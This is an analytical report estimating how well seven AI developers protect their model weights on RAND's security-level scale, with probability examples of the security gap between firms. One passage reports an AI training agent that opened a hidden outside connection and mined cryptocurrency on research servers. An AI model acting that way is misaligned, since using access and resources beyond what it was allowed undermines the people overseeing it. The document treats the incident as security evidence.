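xAI has published some older Grok models and sells access to newer ones. Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4 by 17 October without releasing the weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both appear in Lambert's comparison of open models, but either company could have something stronger that it hasn't announced.

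### xAI

In its current safety framework, in force since 30 June, xAI (2026) promises to keep a written "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed to stop, including sophisticated non-state actors, insiders and state-sponsored actors. A company that could reliably stop all of them would be at SL4 or above, and nobody outside xAI has suggested that xAI is. Designing defences against these attackers is much easier than stopping them, and xAI doesn't say how likely its defences are to work.

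The phrase "Security Goal" comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories are asked to specify which attackers they mean to stop. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter in 2025, so it may have written this passage mainly to satisfy European regulators.

xAI's claims about measures already in place are more useful. It says that it follows standards based on NIST 800-171, which is on RAND's SL3 list, and that it encrypts its weights, restricts access by job role and monitors for unauthorised transfers in real time. But "based on" leaves room for exceptions. Encryption also protects a stolen disk better than a running model, because a server has to decrypt the weights to use them.

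xAI also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an accounting firm checks over several months whether a company follows its own controls. The company chooses which systems to include, and xAI doesn't say whether it included the ones that hold its weights. Together these claims make SL2 more likely than SL1, but they say little about SL3.

xAI used to claim more. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) said its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. That is roughly the criminal half of SL3. Stein-Perlman's reason for doubt was that even Google doesn't claim this. In the 2026 version, xAI lists standards and measures without saying that they are sufficient against such an attacker.

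The Future of Life Institute also found no evidence in July 2026 of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting the company's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. These findings give some reason to doubt xAI's commitments in general, but they are only weak evidence about its security because they don't concern theft.

xAI has leaked keys to its models at least twice. In May 2025 the news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that an employee had left an API key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. A company that searches for such leaks had warned the employee on 2 March, and the key still worked on 30 April. In July the same site reported a second leak, this time by a US government employee whose key worked for more than 50 xAI models.

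Like the key that Anthropic's contractors obtained, these keys gave no way to copy the weights. Such leaks are also common. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported in November 2025 that 65% of the leading private AI companies it checked had exposed working secrets on GitHub. xAI's failure to deactivate the first key for two months is stronger evidence of poor security than the leak, because a company that monitors its systems well should retire a key soon after a warning.

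xAI's own lawsuit is more relevant to insiders. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If that is true, xAI had the same weakness as Google did with Linwei Ding: an employee could walk away with secrets that he could read for his job. xAI did at least act within weeks of the alleged copying, whereas Google took months to notice.

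xAI could be at SL1, SL2 or SL3, and SL2 is the best guess. SL3 would require good defences against insiders, and the public record weakly suggests that xAI lacks them.

### Meta

Meta has published more about protecting weights than any of the other six, but it doesn't say which attackers it expects to stop. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises "heightened access controls" for models that reach its "high" risk threshold. For "critical" models, which are more dangerous, it promises to prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable." The promise for "high" risk models has no such qualification, so the written commitment is weaker for the more dangerous models.

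Meta should already be applying the heightened controls. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, its model Muse Spark probably reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. The report describes five parts of Meta's weight security:

- a central inventory of weights, with a process for finding unregistered copies
- a sensitivity score for each saved version of a model, with stricter controls for higher scores
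- limits on who can read or change the weights
- continuous monitoring for theft and tampering
- a team that studies likely attackers

The inventory is the most interesting item because, by the weakest-route rule, a forgotten copy on a test server can undo every other defence, and a company as large as Meta has many places where a copy could be left. However, Meta doesn't say how many people can reach the weights, whether those people could copy them, or whether an outside team has tested the defences by trying to steal them. Those details would distinguish SL2 from SL3.

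Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers a new version that is better at hacking. Meta could no longer rule out "high" cyber risk before safeguards, but it described the same components of weight security as before. It may have tightened the controls within each component, since its scoring system is supposed to lead to tighter controls.

Meta also writes in the framework that sharply restricting access to a critical model's weights would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development," because more of the team has to work with the model. This suggests that access is normally fairly broad while Meta is building a model, which bears on the risk from insiders. Staff with access may still not be free to copy the weights, since RAND's SL3 measures allow them to use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. Meta may have such software, but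 it hasn't said so.

Meta's safety testing in April also depended on its security. It left out attackers who retrain the model to remove its safeguards, on the assumption that users couldn't get the weights. Someone who stole the weights could have retrained the model this way. In October, Meta published Muse Spark Open, with extra safety training. Lambert thinks this was most likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2. If he is right, anyone who stole that model before October gained a few months' head start and a copy without the extra training. That theft would have little value today, but the weights of Muse Wonder are still worth stealing.

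In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Because Meta was already sending copies to outsiders, no one had to hack the company to get them. The leak is therefore weak evidence of how Meta guards a model it means to keep private, but it shows how quickly a secret can get out once other organisations have it.

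In a September 2025 lawsuit, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could have taken it unnoticed. Meta rejected his account and said he had left because of poor performance. WhatsApp's user data and Meta's model weights are probably on different systems with different rules, but the allegation still weakens the assumption that a big, experienced company controls its staff's access well.

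Meta is plausibly at SL2 or SL3 and unlikely to be at SL1. The argument for SL3 is similar to the one for Google, because Meta also runs its own data centres and has defended a very attractive target for many years. The argument is somewhat weaker for Meta because it has never publicly claimed to meet any RAND level.

### Mistral

Mistral has said the least of the three Western companies. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework, so Mistral presumably had none when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. METR's 2025 list of twelve companies with published frontier safety policies includes xAI and Meta but not Mistral.

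Mistral has made two general promises about security, but outsiders can't determine from them which attackers it can stop now. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul, and so promised to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for its unreleased weights. It later signed the EU code of practice, including its requirement for a Security Goal.

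The EU code may not require much of Mistral, because its security commitment exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. Mistral Large 4 would probably qualify, since it scored 38 on the index that Lambert uses, far below several open Chinese models. The exemption is sensible because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, but it gives Mistral less reason to build strong defences before it has a model that needs them.

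Mistral's website lists SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. Auditors certify a company under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, if it has a system for identifying and handling risks. Both certifications are normal for a company that sells software to banks and governments. Mistral therefore probably has a security programme, but an auditor can award either certification without testing whether a skilled thief could reach the weights.

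The best evidence about Mistral's security is a leak of model weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's models. He blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. He said it was an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly, so the company was presumably not protecting it as closely as its best models.

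Still, the leak points to a weakness in Mistral's business model. Many of its customers want to run models on their own computers, which is partly why Mistral sells to them. RAND lists installations run by other organisations among the places where thieves can find weights. If Mistral gives its strongest closed-weight model to 30 customers, the weights are no more secure than the most careless customer keeps them. Technical protections can help, such as hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs, but Mistral would need them at every site.

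Mistral is most likely at SL1 or SL2, though SL3 is possible for a model it keeps entirely on its own servers. The evidence for SL1 is stronger for models that customers host. Mistral could improve its security a lot just by not distributing its best model.

### Why silence from Chinese companies is weak evidence

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. It did not grade Moonshot, and none of the four is on METR's list. The lack of published frameworks is a poor reason to conclude that the Chinese companies take security less seriously.

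Western companies had particular reasons to publish frameworks. Many signed the Seoul commitments, which called for public frameworks, and the largest now face laws that require them. xAI (2025), for example, wrote that its December 2025 update complied with a new Californian law. Chinese companies mostly answer to Chinese regulators, who can ask for security documents without publishing them. The Institute thinks its ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect their regulatory environment.

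A Bayesian example with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. The prior is a 20% chance of SL1, 50% of SL2 and 30% of SL3. The example assumes that nearly all Chinese developers stay silent about their security, however good it is, while well-protected Western developers usually publish.

| | Chance of silence at SL1, SL2, SL3 | Estimate after silence: SL1, SL2, SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | 95%, 90%, 85% | 21%, 50%, 28% |
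| Western developer | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |

The same lack of disclosure barely changes the estimate for the Chinese developer but doubles the estimated chance that the Western one is at SL1. By this reasoning, the lack of a framework should lower the security estimate more for Mistral than for Alibaba.

Some Chinese companies have also made public security commitments. Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to protect unreleased weights. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments that covered the security of their data and infrastructure. These promises are too general to place any company on RAND's scale, but some Western ones are almost as vague.

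### DeepSeek and its open database

DeepSeek has the worst security lapse on record among the four Chinese developers. In January 2025, days after R1 made the company famous, researchers at Wiz took only a few minutes to find one of its databases on the open internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services.

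Anyone with a web browser could have run commands on the database. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and other files from the same server, depending on the server's settings, but its researchers chose not to try. Wiz's chief technology officer said that DeepSeek closed the hole within an hour of hearing about it, and that it had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

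An OC1 attacker could have done all of this at no cost, so DeepSeek's protection of its users' chats was below SL1. It is less clear how well DeepSeek protected its weights. It had already published V3 and R1, its best models at the time, so their weights weren't secret. Nobody has shown whether the exposed keys worked only for the chat service or could also have led to unreleased models or training code.

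The lapse is also almost two years old. DeepSeek was then a small company whose user base had grown enormously within weeks, and such mistakes are common in those conditions. A company embarrassed by a lapse may improve its security quickly. For January 2025, SL1 or lower was the most plausible rating. For December 2026 it is still a reasonable guess, but SL2 is about as likely and SL3 is possible.

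DeepSeek seems to have been stricter with its own staff. The technology publication The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees had to hand in their passports to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the company, and could not travel abroad freely. Such a rule protects algorithmic secrets a little by making it harder for foreign spies and recruiters to meet researchers, but it wouldn't have kept anyone out of the database.

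### Alibaba's older security department

Alibaba is the best example of a Chinese developer that isn't badly protected. It has run online shops and payments for more than 20 years and owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so criminals have long had good reason to attack it. The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba's approach to safety as having two layers, one in the team that builds the Qwen models and one in the company's own security team, which a start-up would have to build from scratch.

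Alibaba Cloud's security team is skilled. In November 2021 one of its engineers, Chen Zhaojun, reported the flaw later known as Log4Shell, one of the most serious software vulnerabilities of the decade. The Chinese government then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the authorities quickly enough. The punishment is a reason Chinese companies might disclose little about flaws in their own systems.

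Alibaba Cloud holds many security certificates, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and approval under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, China's compulsory system for grading network security. Like FedRAMP authorizations in the United States, these certificates apply to particular services. They are good evidence that customers' data gets professional protection, but weaker evidence about the security of the machines on which Alibaba trains Qwen.

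*Let It Flow*, a late-2025 paper from a team connected to Alibaba, describes an incident on the research machines used to train an AI agent called ROME. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from them. The researchers first suspected a hacker or a misconfigured network rule, then found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency.

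This is mixed evidence about Alibaba's security. The firewall flagged the traffic without a tip from outside, which is better than Anthropic and OpenAI did in some of their 2026 incidents. But a program on a training server could open an outside connection, which a thief would need to copy weights. The paper concerned a research model, so Alibaba may well keep its flagship model on a stricter network.

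In 2022 a hacker offered to sell records on about a billion Chinese residents, stolen from a database that the Shanghai police kept on Alibaba's cloud. Researchers found that someone had left a page for managing the database open to the internet without a password for more than a year. The police may have made this mistake rather than Alibaba, in which case it reveals little about how Alibaba protects its own files.

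The argument from maturity has the same limits for Alibaba as for Google, but it is stronger than any argument available for the smaller Chinese companies. Alibaba could plausibly be at SL2 or SL3, but SL2 is more likely because nobody has published evidence about its defences against insiders.

### Moonshot and Z.ai

Moonshot is the hardest of the seven to place. The start-up, founded in 2023, publishes its best models soon after launch, so it has had little reason to build expensive defences. That doesn't show its security is weak, and few outsiders have had reason to check. SL1 and SL2 are the most plausible levels, but this estimate is based almost entirely on the kind of company it is.

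There is slightly more evidence on Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The Institute credits it with some useful measures for responding to incidents and for handling threats from models it uses internally. Neither is the same as protecting weights, but a company that can respond to one kind of incident is probably better prepared for a theft too. This slightly favours SL2 over SL1.

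Small companies do have the advantage of fewer people to corrupt. Dean assumed that in 2024 the leading American developer had about 1,000 employees and the leading Chinese one about 200, and that 0.5% of the American staff were spies or under pressure from one. If the same rate applied to both companies and each person's risk were independent, the chance of at least one compromised employee would be over 99% for 1,000 people and 63% for 200. Dean thought the Chinese rate was a little lower, which would widen the difference. His figures are guesses, and even one insider can be enough. But a start-up that gives every employee access to everything might have no more people with access to its weights than a large company that restricts access to a few departments.

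### Did Chinese developers have a reason to invest?

Dean argued in April 2025 that leading Chinese companies would spend little on security before 2026. His reasoning was mostly about DeepSeek, which published its models and followed the American leaders closely. Such a company loses little if someone steals its weights and gains from sharing ideas with other Chinese developers. He expected this to change around mid-2026 with the state-backed national project in his scenario, mainly because China would fear American sabotage.

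The first part of the argument has held up fairly well. The database found in January 2025 is what one would expect from a company that had put little effort into security. In November 2026 Moonshot was still giving away the weights of its flagship model, which by then rivalled the best American models on some tests. A developer that plans to publish its weights in two weeks has little reason to spend heavily on protecting them until then.

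But Dean generalised too much from DeepSeek. Alibaba kept the weights of an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025, so at least one large Chinese developer had valuable secret weights well before 2026. The report of confiscated passports also suggests that DeepSeek, or somebody in government, already wanted to protect its researchers' knowledge a month before Dean published his forecast. He had expected Chinese companies to stay relaxed about algorithmic secrets for much longer.

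Alibaba's decision about Qwen4-Max fits his view that Chinese companies would become more secretive as they caught up, but there is a simpler commercial explanation. Stan reports that Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens, and if the weights were public, any cloud company could run the model and charge less. Either motive gives Alibaba a reason to protect the weights, but that doesn't show it has protected them well, because a company can want better security for years before it gets it.

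The merger that Dean predicted does not seem to have happened. In November 2026 Alibaba was still advertising that Qwen4-Max had beaten Moonshot's Kimi on coding tests, which would be strange if both companies belonged to one national project. The state could still be secretly helping each company. Without evidence of that, it would be a mistake to credit Chinese developers with the state protection in his scenario.

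### Which company is worst protected?

The table gives rough ranges for December 2026, which are judgements from limited evidence. The ranges for the smaller companies are wide mostly because there is so little published information.

| Developer | Most plausible levels | Main reason for a lower placement | Main reason for a higher placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | SL2 or SL3 | No named attackers; possibly broad staff access | Long experience; detailed list of measures |
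| Alibaba | SL2 or SL3 | Little known about research systems or insiders | Mature cloud and security business |
| xAI | SL1 to SL3, probably SL2 | Slow response to a leaked key; alleged insider theft | Claims to follow a standard on RAND's SL3 list |
| Z.ai | SL1 or SL2 | Young company that publishes its models | Some arrangements for responding to incidents |
| Mistral | SL1 or SL2 | Copies on customers' computers; a past leak of weights | Certificates; can keep its best model in-house |
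| DeepSeek | SL1 or SL2 | Database open to anyone in 2025 | Quick repair; almost two years to improve |
| Moonshot | SL1 or SL2 | Little incentive to guard weights for long | No known theft, which is very weak evidence |

Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot are the most likely to be the worst-protected developer, and there isn't enough evidence to rank the three. Two of them are Chinese, but this reflects the number of Chinese companies on the list more than the quality of Chinese security.

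The answer also depends on which companies count. If the comparison covers only developers that are keeping a frontier model secret, Moonshot drops out, and Z.ai and DeepSeek might too. Mistral might also drop out, because its models are well behind the frontier. That would leave Meta, Alibaba and xAI. Of these, xAI, an American company, is probably the worst protected.

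## Whether the gap is one level or several

SL1 is the lowest level on RAND's scale, so the gap between the best- and worst-protected developers is at most the best developer's level minus one. If the best is at SL3 and the worst is at SL1, the gap is two levels. A gap of three or more levels would require a developer at SL4 or above.

A developer that couldn't reliably stop even amateurs would fall below the scale, at level 0, where Dean placed the leading Chinese company for 2024. Including level 0 would add one level to the maximum gap. DeepSeek protected its users' chats that poorly in January 2025, but nobody has shown that any developer protects secret weights so poorly.

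### Whether anyone is at SL4

How large the gap could be depends mostly on Google DeepMind's true security level. The December 2026 reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and nobody has made a serious case that any company other than Google DeepMind is at SL4. A gap of three levels therefore almost certainly requires Google DeepMind to be at SL4.

Google's plans suggest that it does not protect all its best models at SL4. In April 2026 it raised the security it recommends for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the updated policy, Google calls the new standard "Security Level 2+." It consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors, roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop. Google presumably chose the name because it was adding some protection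 against these attackers without promising to stop them reliably. A company that already protected all its best models at SL4 would have little reason to create a standard between SL2 and SL3.

This isn't conclusive, because Google could protect its newest Gemini much better than the recommended minimum of SL2+. But its policy calls for stronger defences only as its models become more dangerous, which suggests that it hasn't built all those defences in advance.

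Building SL4 defences early would also be expensive, and RAND expects them to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the lower levels do. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could cost OpenAI and Anthropic a lot. Google has more money than either, but its researchers would dislike the restrictions just as much.

According to Faisal's account of Anthropic's August risk report, the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure enough against sophisticated insiders and states using novel attacks. Anthropic can't inspect Google's defences, and a company that admits a weakness has a motive to say that its rivals share it. The standard it used may also be higher than SL4, which requires a developer to stop most standard state operations but not every novel attack. Still, Anthropic rents computing power from Google and competes with it for staff,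 so it probably knows more about Google's security than most outsiders do.

Thiergart's remark that a few labs might be starting on SL4 is limited evidence that any has reached it, since a company can adopt several SL4 measures and remain at SL3. The evidence seems to support at most about a 10% chance that the best developer is at SL4.

### What the gap means in attackers' budgets

Attacker budgets make the size of the gap easier to picture. RAND's attacker budget for SL3 is 100 times its budget for SL2 and 1,000 times its budget for SL1.

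These factors compare the lower edges of the levels, and a real developer can be anywhere between two edges. Let b be the largest budget that a developer can probably withstand. A developer at SL2 has a b somewhere from $10,000 up to just under $1 million, and one at SL3 has a b from $1 million up to just under $10 million. The true ratio between two developers can therefore be much smaller or larger than the ratio between RAND's budgets:

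| Levels compared | Ratio of RAND's budgets | Possible ratio of b |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 and SL3 | 100 | just over 1 to just under 1,000 |
| SL1 and SL3 | 1,000 | just over 100 to just under 10,000 |
| SL1 and SL4 | 10,000 | just over 1,000 to just under 1,000,000 |

If one company could withstand a $900,000 operation and another a $1.1 million one, they would be a full level apart but have almost the same security. This could easily be true of two companies "at or just below" SL3. A gap between SL1 and SL3 can't be that small, because the budgets of the operations the two companies could withstand would differ by a factor of at least about 100.

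Measuring by labour gives a similar result. RAND's OC1 attacker is one person working for several days, and its OC3 gang is ten people working for several months. If "several days" means five and "several months" means 100 working days, the gang can put in 200 times as much work. Neither money nor labour is a good measure for insiders, who may need very little of either.

### The case for about one level

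If no developer has reached SL4, a two-level gap requires the best developer to be at SL3 and the worst to be at SL1. The gap is therefore smaller if either the best developer is below SL3 or the worst is above SL1.

Whether the gap is more than one level depends partly on how many staff at the best-protected developers can reach the weights. Dean expected leading American companies to find broad access so useful that they would stay at level 2 until 2026. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens. If they are right, and every developer still gives access to hundreds, no developer has closed the insider route. The weakest-route rule would then put all of them at SL2 or below, and the gap could be no more than one level, however good their other defences were.

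Other experts told RAND that such a large cut was unnecessary, unrealistic or not worthwhile. RAND thinks more restrictive software can ease much of the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. A company with 1,000 authorised users and only 20 people who could copy the weights might then be fairly safe. Outsiders don't know how many people could copy the weights at any of the leading companies, and Dean's figure of 1,000 was an assumption about 2024.

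Later evidence mostly supports the argument. Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders, Google added insider measures to its recommended minimum only in April 2026, and Brianna Rosen said that OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully at SL3. But the reviewers apparently thought SL3 was possible for both companies. Insider risk plausibly keeps every developer at SL2, but it is somewhat more likely that at least one company has restricted copying enough to reach SL3.

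At the bottom end, the argument is that even a careless developer gets a lot of security from its suppliers. RAND notes that companies gain protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and it advises those at SL1 to rely on existing security products instead of inventing their own. A start-up that rents servers from a large cloud company also gets guarded buildings and well-tested login systems. Dean thought key parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security probably relied on products such as Nvidia's confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip processes it. A smaller company can buy many of the same products.

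However, RAND's point about cloud providers comes from its discussion of SL1. Reaching SL2 depends on applying good practice across the whole company without leaving "blind spots," which a supplier can't do for its customers. The Shanghai police's exposed database, for example, was on Alibaba's cloud. Some developers, such as xAI, which built its own data centre in Memphis, also rely less on cloud companies. Sharing suppliers therefore makes it unlikely that many developers are below SL1, but it is a poor reason to put the weakest at SL2.

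Ordinary good practice might raise the weakest developers further. Many of RAND's experts believed that plenty of organisations, including some outside AI, already had many of the measures listed for the lower levels. In its later report on algorithmic secrets, RAND describes the two lowest levels as "security hygiene" that most organisations handling sensitive methods could adopt quickly. Those levels apply to methods, not weights, but the basic measures are similar.

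Companies often don't make security improvements that they could make quickly. Between 2015 and 2018, criminals used the SamSam ransomware to attack organisations through software flaws known since 2010 to 2012. The victims had failed to install updates for about three years or more. According to RAND, the criminals had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. RAND also scores the average technology company's defences at roughly SL1, so an ordinary company would need to improve to reach SL2.

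A frontier developer is more likely to be at SL2 than an average technology company because it has more money and more reason to worry. This difference is smaller if the developer soon publishes its weights. For the weakest developers, SL1 and SL2 seem about equally likely.

### The case for two levels or more

The usual argument for a large gap is that some developers have had professional security departments for decades and others are start-ups. Dean noted that even the leading American AI companies had "startup-level security not long ago." RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of modern, well-built foundations, which let a security team control and monitor its systems and respond when something goes wrong. Google, Meta and Alibaba have had many years to build these foundations, while Moonshot has had about three.

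Experience doesn't guarantee SL3, though. RAND lists Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, citing the 2022 theft of source code by Lapsus$, which also stole from Nvidia. Microsoft was then more than 45 years old. An insider stole from Google in the same period, and Thiergart mentions that theft to show how poor security was even at a company most people regard as a leader.

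RAND also describes how attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Most criminals probably couldn't have carried out that attack, so it is compatible with SL3, but it is another reason to doubt that a good reputation is enough for SL4.

Young companies can also hire security staff from Google or Microsoft to build the kind of team RAND's SL3 list calls for, one with experience from a range of leading organisations. They will have fewer forgotten servers to protect, too. A company's age is a reasonable guide to how many of its attack routes are well defended, but its security level depends on its worst-defended route, where older companies have less of an advantage.

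Google DeepMind has published a safety framework and the Chinese developers apparently haven't, which is some evidence for a large gap, but the contrast exaggerates the likely difference in their defences. Publishing a standard probably has some effect, because a company's security team can cite it when asking for money. But according to the review of Google's updated policy, the policy still depends on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The lack of a framework is also weak evidence about a Chinese company's security.

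Thiergart's estimate from May 2025 is the most direct support for a gap of two levels. The labs she thought might be starting on SL4 would be at SL3 by RAND's rules, and those she placed far below the rest could hardly be higher than SL1. Taken literally, her estimate implies a gap of at least two levels, though the weak labs have had a year and a half since then to improve.

Better AI hacking tools probably make a two-level gap more likely, because they can push a company from SL2 to SL1 more easily than from SL3 to SL2. If the best developers have kept up with the new tools and the worst have not, the gap has widened since 2025 even if every company's defences have improved.

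### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how uncertain the gap is even with fairly definite views about two companies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leading developer has a 35% chance of being at SL2, 55% at SL3 and 10% at SL4. A weak developer has a 50% chance of being at SL1, 40% at SL2 and 10% at SL3. If the two are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the two chances:

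| | Weak developer at SL1 | Weak developer at SL2 | Weak developer at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at SL2 | 17.5% (gap of 1) | 14% (no gap) | 3.5% (gap of −1) |
| Leader at SL3 | 27.5% (gap of 2) | 22% (gap of 1) | 5.5% (no gap) |
| Leader at SL4 | 5% (gap of 3) | 4% (gap of 2) | 1% (gap of 1) |

Adding up the cells gives a 23% chance that the gap is zero or negative, 40.5% that it is one level and 36.5% that it is two or more. A negative gap means that the supposedly weaker developer is better protected. One level is the most likely gap, but its probability is below 50%. The 5% chance of a three-level gap comes entirely from the possibility that the leader is at SL4.

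Independence is a doubtful assumption, because some mistakes would affect both placements. If an analyst underestimates what criminals can do with AI, for instance, both developers are probably less secure than the analyst thinks. Other mistakes would push the two placements in opposite directions. Suppose the leader publishes a lot about its security and the weak developer publishes nothing. If openness is a good guide to security, the leader is probably near the top of its range and the weak developer near the bottom, but if not, they may be much closer together.

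The next table keeps the same chances for each developer and changes only how the two are related:

| Relation between the errors | Gap of zero or less | Gap of one | Gap of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| Always in the same direction | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| Always in opposite directions | 35% | 15% | 50% |

The average gap is 1.15 levels in all three rows (though an average of ranks has limited meaning), but the chance of a gap of two or more levels varies from 15% to 50%. Errors in the same direction seem more common in practice, because the analyst applies the same reading of RAND's definitions and the same beliefs about attackers to both companies. If the first and second rows each get half of the probability, the chance of a one-level gap is 63% and the chance of a gap of two or more is 26%.

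### Why comparing extremes exaggerates the gap

The example compares two developers chosen in advance. An analyst who rates a whole list of developers and subtracts the lowest rating from the highest will usually overestimate the gap, because the highest rating is likely to be too high and the lowest too low.

Suppose that eight developers are all truly at SL2, so the real gap is zero. The analyst rates each one correctly with probability 0.6, one level too high with probability 0.2 and one level too low with probability 0.2. The ratings span two levels whenever at least one is too high and at least one is too low. The chance that none of the eight is too high is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the chance that none is too low is the same. Both include the case where all eight are correct, which has a probability of 0.6⁸, or about 2%, so the calculation has to add it back once:

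1 − 2 × 0.8⁸ + 0.6⁸ ≈ 0.68

The analyst would therefore find a two-level gap about 68% of the time, even though all eight developers were equally secure. With the same error rates, the chance of a false two-level gap rises from 8% for two developers to 79% for ten.

Best guesses for the ten main developers range from about SL1 to SL3, so errors of this size alone could produce the whole range. That is a good reason not to treat the range as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the real gap is zero, because some of the differences rest on specific evidence. For example, a company that leaves a database open to the internet has a worse record than one that doesn't, whatever the analyst's error rate. If the analyst makes the same error about every company, all the ratings move together and the range doesn't widen.

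The opposite mistake is to use the gap between one leader and one weak developer as the gap for the whole industry. Every additional weak developer makes it more likely that the worst one is at SL1. Suppose three weak developers each have the chances in the worked example. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is at SL1 is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance that the leader is two or more levels above the worst of them rises from 36.5% to 58%.

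That figure is probably too high because the three companies' security levels aren't independent. The reasons for suspecting Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot of being at SL1 overlap a lot because all three are young companies that have published little about their defences. If all three were certain to be at the same level, the chance would go back to 36.5%. For the illustrative companies, the chance is somewhere between the two figures, so a gap of one level and a gap of two are about equally plausible when the comparison includes several weak developers.

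### Western and Chinese developers

People sometimes describe the security gap as a gap between Western and Chinese companies. The evidence doesn't fit this very well, because the companies within each group differ so much. The following placements are one set that is consistent with the evidence on each company, and they are only illustrative:

| Level | Western developers | Chinese developers |
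|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Google DeepMind | none |
| SL2 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | Alibaba, Z.ai |
| SL1 | Mistral | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

In this example, the gap is two levels within the Western group and one level within the Chinese group. The typical Western developer is at SL2, while the Chinese companies are evenly split between SL1 and SL2, so the difference between the groups is less than one level. Removing every Chinese company would leave the overall gap at two levels, and removing Mistral as well would reduce it to one.

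Comparing pairs avoids averaging the levels. There are 24 ways to pair a Western developer with a Chinese one. The Western developer is at a higher level in 12 of them, the two are at the same level in 10, and the Chinese developer is higher in 2. Western developers do better on the whole, but a developer's country would be a poor way to guess its level.

The Western group's span is wider partly because it has six members instead of four, and partly because its members differ from one another. Google and Mistral differ more in age, size and how they distribute their models than Google and Alibaba do.

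Dean's forecast is a rare published comparison between the two countries. He puts the gap between the leading American and Chinese companies at 1.7 levels for December 2024, 1.5 for December 2025 and −0.1 for December 2026. After he rounds each company's level down, the gap goes from two levels to one to zero. The fall from two to one comes mostly from the rounding, and the fall to zero depends on the national project in his scenario. If he had based the Chinese figures on Alibaba instead of DeepSeek, the 2024 gap would probably have been smaller.

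A developer's nationality may matter more in future. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries where intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. RAND doesn't name any countries, but a Chinese company could hardly keep out its own government. If the home government counts as an attacker, Chinese developers may be unable to reach SL4 however well they defend against foreigners. This doesn't affect the gap while every developer is at SL3 or below, but it would widen the gap if a Western company reached SL4 and its own government could not simply demand the weights.

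## Which observations would most narrow the estimate

An observation about a developer's security is more useful when it could change the estimate more, when outsiders are more likely to obtain it, and when the company would find it harder to fake.

The illustrative strong developer (35% SL2, 55% SL3, 10% SL4) and weak developer (50% SL1, 40% SL2, 10% SL3) have a 36.5% chance of being two or more levels apart. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no matter with probability p by its variance, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is certain. Here it is 0.365 × 0.635, or about 0.232. The table shows how the chance of a two-level gap would change if an analyst learned one developer's level exactly:

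| What the analyst learns | Chance of learning this | Chance of a gap of two or more afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong developer is at SL2 | 35% | 0% |
| Strong developer is at SL3 | 55% | 50% |
| Strong developer is at SL4 | 10% | 90% |
| Weak developer is at SL1 | 50% | 65% |
| Weak developer is at SL2 | 40% | 10% |
| Weak developer is at SL3 | 10% | 0% |

Averaged over the possible answers, learning the strong developer's level reduces the variance to 0.147, removing about 37% of it, and learning the weak developer's level reduces it to 0.150, removing about 35%. The remaining 28% or so disappears only when the analyst knows both.

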